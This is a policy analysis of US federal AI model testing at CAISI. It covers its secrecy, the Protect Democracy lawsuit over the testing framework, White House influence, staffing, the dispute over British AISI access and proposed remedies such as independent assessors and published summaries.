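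Skadden's lawyers think the voluntary federal framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. One possible model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by brokers and supervised by a federal agency, that can fine or ban brokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that the industry and the administration could soon agree on something similar for AI, and that its success would depend on its design. Such a body could pay higher salaries than CAISI and update its tests without waiting for Congress. But there are thousands of brokerage firms and only a handful of leading AI developers, so each developer would pay a much larger share of the regulator's budget and could have more influence over it.

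## Are the testers independent, and can the public see the results?

Even a voluntary test can put pressure on a developer if customers, journalists and lawmakers learn the result, but in the United States they seldom do. CAISI's recent public reports on what models can do cover Chinese open-weight models, while most of its tests of unreleased American models stay private.

### What the US centre publishes

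| Information | Is it public? |
|---|---|
| Results for Chinese open-weight models | Yes, often in detail |
| Results for American models already in use | Some, as comparisons in reports on Chinese models |
| Results for unreleased American models | Mostly just what the developers choose to say |
| Questions in the centre's secret tests | No |
| Guidance on how to test | Yes |
| Text of the federal testing framework | No |

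CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published reports on only a few of them. It has disclosed at least one test of an unreleased model. NIST's list of the centre's news includes a pre-deployment test conducted jointly with its British counterpart when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute.

The division between Chinese and American models isn't absolute either, because CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 also gives scores for an American model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had shared that model with only about 40 organisations in April, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The government evidently thought it was safe to publish some figures about a dangerous model.

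For unreleased models, the public has to rely mainly on the companies that made them to learn what testers found. When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic itself reported CAISI's praise for the safeguards. That account may be fair, but a company has little reason to quote a tester's criticism, and a reader who sees only the praise can't tell whether the tester also had criticisms.

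### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, were worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

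CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released it on July 17. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later, and the report on GLM-5.3 came after that. The Associated Press statement, carried by ABC News in November, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad.

The pause probably never applied to Chinese open-weight models. It was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order, but CAISI released the GLM-5.2 report two weeks before the White House says it finalised the testing framework. Officials may have lifted the pause early or made an exception, but a standing exemption would explain all three reports. An exemption would also make sense because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it. Publishing a report gives criminals little they couldn't discover themselves, and it warns American companies that might use the model.

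If so, the pause may have changed less than it appeared from the headlines. The centre became CAISI in June 2025, a year before the reported order, and NIST's list includes no separate capability report on an American model since then. The officials may have blocked reports that CAISI was about to publish, or they may have formalised its existing practice of not publishing such reports.

The reports on Chinese models may have changed too. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary in August about reports that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in these models. The administration had told CAISI in its own AI Action Plan to study this and publish evaluations "as appropriate". None of the key findings CAISI listed for GLM-5.2 concerns censorship. The omission is puzzling, because such findings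 would embarrass China without harming US security. Khanna asked why the reports were blocked and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, has also objected. In a letter to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd accepted that adversaries might steal American technology or attack it with malicious prompts, but argued that published findings help other researchers and companies to test models. Both reports he cited as useful were about DeepSeek, so granting his request would not necessarily lead CAISI to publish results on American models.

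### The lawsuit over the testing framework

The order's voluntary testing framework is a separate secret, and the fight over its text began within days of its completion.

On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), the group asked for the complete text within 20 business days. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

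On September 1, the group sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices that Cairncross and Kratsios run. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to make the agencies process the requests faster. As part of its argument, Protect Democracy (2026) pointed out that Congress was debating legal protections that were due to expire on September 30, and that a government programme called GOLD EAGLE depended on them. Records released after the debate would be of little use to the people taking part in it.

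The first release came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but around the start of November The Information reported that Cairncross's office had still declined, in a letter to Protect Democracy, to produce key documents.

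Protect Democracy's two main complaints are that the government is now choosing which companies may release their models and which customers get access, and that it has no legal authority to do so. Both go further than the published order, which describes a voluntary scheme. A president can generally tell agencies to run a voluntary programme, but a compulsory one would need a basis in law. In June, however, the government forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, so it is reasonable to ask how voluntary the framework is in practice. The government won't release the framework's text, which would help to answer that.

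### How much needs to be secret?

Some secrecy is easy to defend. If the classified test draws on undisclosed software flaws or knowledge of weapons, publishing the questions would reveal them to attackers. Publishing the threshold would also make it easier to avoid. A developer that didn't want a 30-day government review could run its own estimates with a weak scaffold, score just under the threshold and never ask for a ruling.

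Publishing results can be risky even if the test questions stay secret. Criminals can learn from a report that a model is unusually good at hacking power stations, and so which model to steal or jailbreak. Releasing the report before the stations' owners have fixed the flaws may do more harm than good. Developers also take part voluntarily, and some would probably stop if every bad result were published immediately.

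These arguments for secrecy are much weaker for the rules of the scheme. Knowing which companies take part, what legal authority the scheme has, or how a developer can challenge a decision doesn't help anyone hack a power station. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, told Marcus that secrecy on this scale is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". She also mentioned avoidable mistakes, which may be more likely. Outsiders caught many such mistakes in public benchmarks, but nobody outside a small group can check the classified test.

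Favouritism is a risk because the framework gives some organisations early access to powerful models. A bank or software company that gets a model a month before its rivals can repair its systems first, and may gain commercially in other ways. If nobody knows the criteria, a company the government rejects can't show that it qualified. The public can't tell whether the government chose its partners for their importance or for their political connections.

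As a reasonable compromise, the government could keep the questions, the exact threshold and any unrepaired flaws secret, and publish the rest of the framework. It could also say when it has tested a model and release more detail once the developer has fixed the problems. Security researchers often handle software flaws this way, telling the company first and the public later.

### Who runs the centre?

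CAISSI is formally part of NIST, a scientific agency. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, describes it as "a research unit reporting directly to the NIST Director". But the White House's role has grown since the spring.

According to an October 12 Reuters summary, The Information reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the centre. It also reported that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to both men. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, so their accounts are harder to check than NIST's website, but both reports describe efforts to have the centre's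 officials report to the White House.

The administration's explanation, given to The Information by a White House official, is that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. This reasoning has some merit, because the centre's findings are useless if the people deciding whether to restrict a model don't hear them. Some outsiders also told the Associated Press that closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and money.

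The drawback is that political officials get more chances to influence the results. They could delay a report that would hurt a company they like, or rush out one that would hurt a company they dislike. The critics are worried about what might happen, and none of these accounts describes officials changing a test score. But Cairncross would be in an especially strong position to influence the results. He reportedly helped to stop CAISI's public reports, and his office is withholding the framework documents. He would now also supervise some of the people who do the testing.

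The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. A department spokesman said Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had the "scientific leadership" the job needed.

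It was fair to ask about Burns's background, because he had just left Anthropic and would have overseen tests of it and all its competitors. But the department could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. His abrupt removal may lead future directors to conclude that they need to keep the White House happy, particularly when they test a company it dislikes.

Fall left in July, after about three months. Khanna's letter calls this a resignation in one place and cites reports that the White House forced him out in another. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been the centre's acting director since then, and the centre still had no permanent head in early November. For now, Raman holds both the top job at the centre and the post to which its head formally reports. That leaves the staff without a separate manager who might have protected them from political pressure, or at least noticed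 it.

### Money and staff

CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for the British body. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, CAISI could employ at most 40 people and UK AISI at most 320. The true numbers must be lower, because both bodies also need money for other things, such as computing.

The American centre has many duties for its size. The AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks, which it divides among six teams. One team tests models' hacking ability, another tests their chemical and biological ability, and a third compares American and foreign models. At the end of September none of the six teams was hiring, although the Associated Press reports that people had left. Employees must be US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers who work in the United States.

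A shortage of money can make a tester depend more on the companies it tests, because a small team has less time to build its own tests and more reason to accept a developer's data. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may want a stronger tester, or may prefer one federal body to a variety of state rules. Either way, the request doesn't make the centre less independent if the money comes from Congress.

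Like CAISI, UK AISI is part of a government department, and its testing before release is voluntary. However well funded it is, it depends on developers for access, so it must stay on good terms with them. But it has published results on the hacking abilities of named American models, and a detailed report on its own failure to control its tests in July 2026. These publications are better evidence of its independence than its position within government.

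### The dispute over British access

In September UK AISI learned that the US government could easily interrupt that access. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. A British official confirmed the report the next day.

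The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. A senior official gave Politico a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access as quickly as possible. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. METR, a private American group, did test Mythos 5.1 before release.

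Giving American agencies a head start has some logic when a model can find flaws in American computers. It is harder to see why an allied government's testers should be a greater danger than the private American organisations that already had the model. What matters for security is how well each organisation protects its access, and nationality says little about that. (UK AISI's own incident in July was a real reason for caution, but it isn't the reason that the official gave.)

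The order of testing matters because there is little time before release. If a developer finishes a model 30 days before its planned release and the American agencies use the whole 30 days allowed under the framework, UK AISI would get the model on release day at the earliest, unless the US government had accepted UK AISI as a trusted partner. Any flaw it then found would already be in a product that people were using. In 2025 it had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even a short delay could leave it no time to test a model before release.

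On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access without defying the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI has since tested Mythos 5.1, at least in its simulations of supply-chain attacks.

Britain therefore lost access to at least one important model and then regained it, without any change in the law. The White House could make the same request again. That possibility weakens one of the best checks on the American centre, because a second government tester can reveal a mistake or an omission only if it has access to the same model. An agreement between the two governments to let both test at the same time would be safer, although either could still withdraw.

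### Four possible remedies

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standards for the classified test and decides which models meet them, so nobody else with the right expertise can catch errors. In October it proposed bringing in federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term contracts.

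They suit the job because they already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with AI and computer security. Their contracts also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation compares the plan to the government's scheme for approving cloud computing services, in which outside assessors examine a service and federal officials decide whether to approve it.

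The federation admits that another assessor would take time and money, but thinks the cost would be manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. Time may be the bigger difficulty. If an assessor needed ten days of a 30-day review, the agencies would have to do their testing in the remaining 20 days or test alongside it. Every extra organisation with access to an unreleased model also gives thieves another target.

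The proposal would do more to make assessors independent of companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. An assessor that relied on the department for most of its income might hesitate to tell the NSA that its test was wrong, or to clear a model from Anthropic, with which the department has been in open conflict. A sponsor outside defence, such as the Energy Department, would reduce this problem, though it would still answer to the president.

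A second remedy is to have one body set the threshold and another apply it. That would make it harder to move the threshold to catch a particular company's model or let it through. The federation's plan would only partly separate these roles, because federal agencies would keep the final decision and the NSA would still help to set the standard. Under a full separation, NIST might define the test and the NSA run it. Both bodies would need cleared experts, who are scarce, and somebody would have to settle their disagreements. If NIST set a poor threshold, the NSA might have to apply it for months after noticing the mistake.

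The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A company that runs part of the electricity grid might qualify because of what it protects, regardless of who owns it. This would address favouritism most directly, since a rejected company could point to the criterion it met. The criteria could also state whether allied governments' testers qualify, which would have been useful in September. NIST would need to consult the security agencies and revise the criteria as models changed. Overly specific criteria might show attackers where to look for a powerful model, while very general ones would leave officials with as much discretion as they have now.

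Unclassified summaries would help the public most. For each American model, the centre could publish the dates of the test, the kind of access it had, the number of attempts and a general finding. It could also say whether anything it left out would change the conclusion, as METR tried to do with its assessment of Anthropic. Readers could then distinguish a month of serious attacks from an afternoon with a public account, though they still couldn't check the finding itself. Somebody would have to review each summary for secrets, which would be a real burden for a small centre. It should be manageable, because a useful summary could fit on two pages, compared with 21 for CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2.

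Publishing the partner criteria and short summaries would be the easiest first step, because it requires no new organisation and gives no one else access to a model. Outside assessors would add more technical scrutiny but would cost more. None of the four remedies would prevent the White House from removing another director after four days. To prevent that, Congress would have to protect the centre's head by law, for example with a fixed term or limits on the grounds for dismissal. Even then, the courts might not uphold strict limits on the president's power to dismiss officials.
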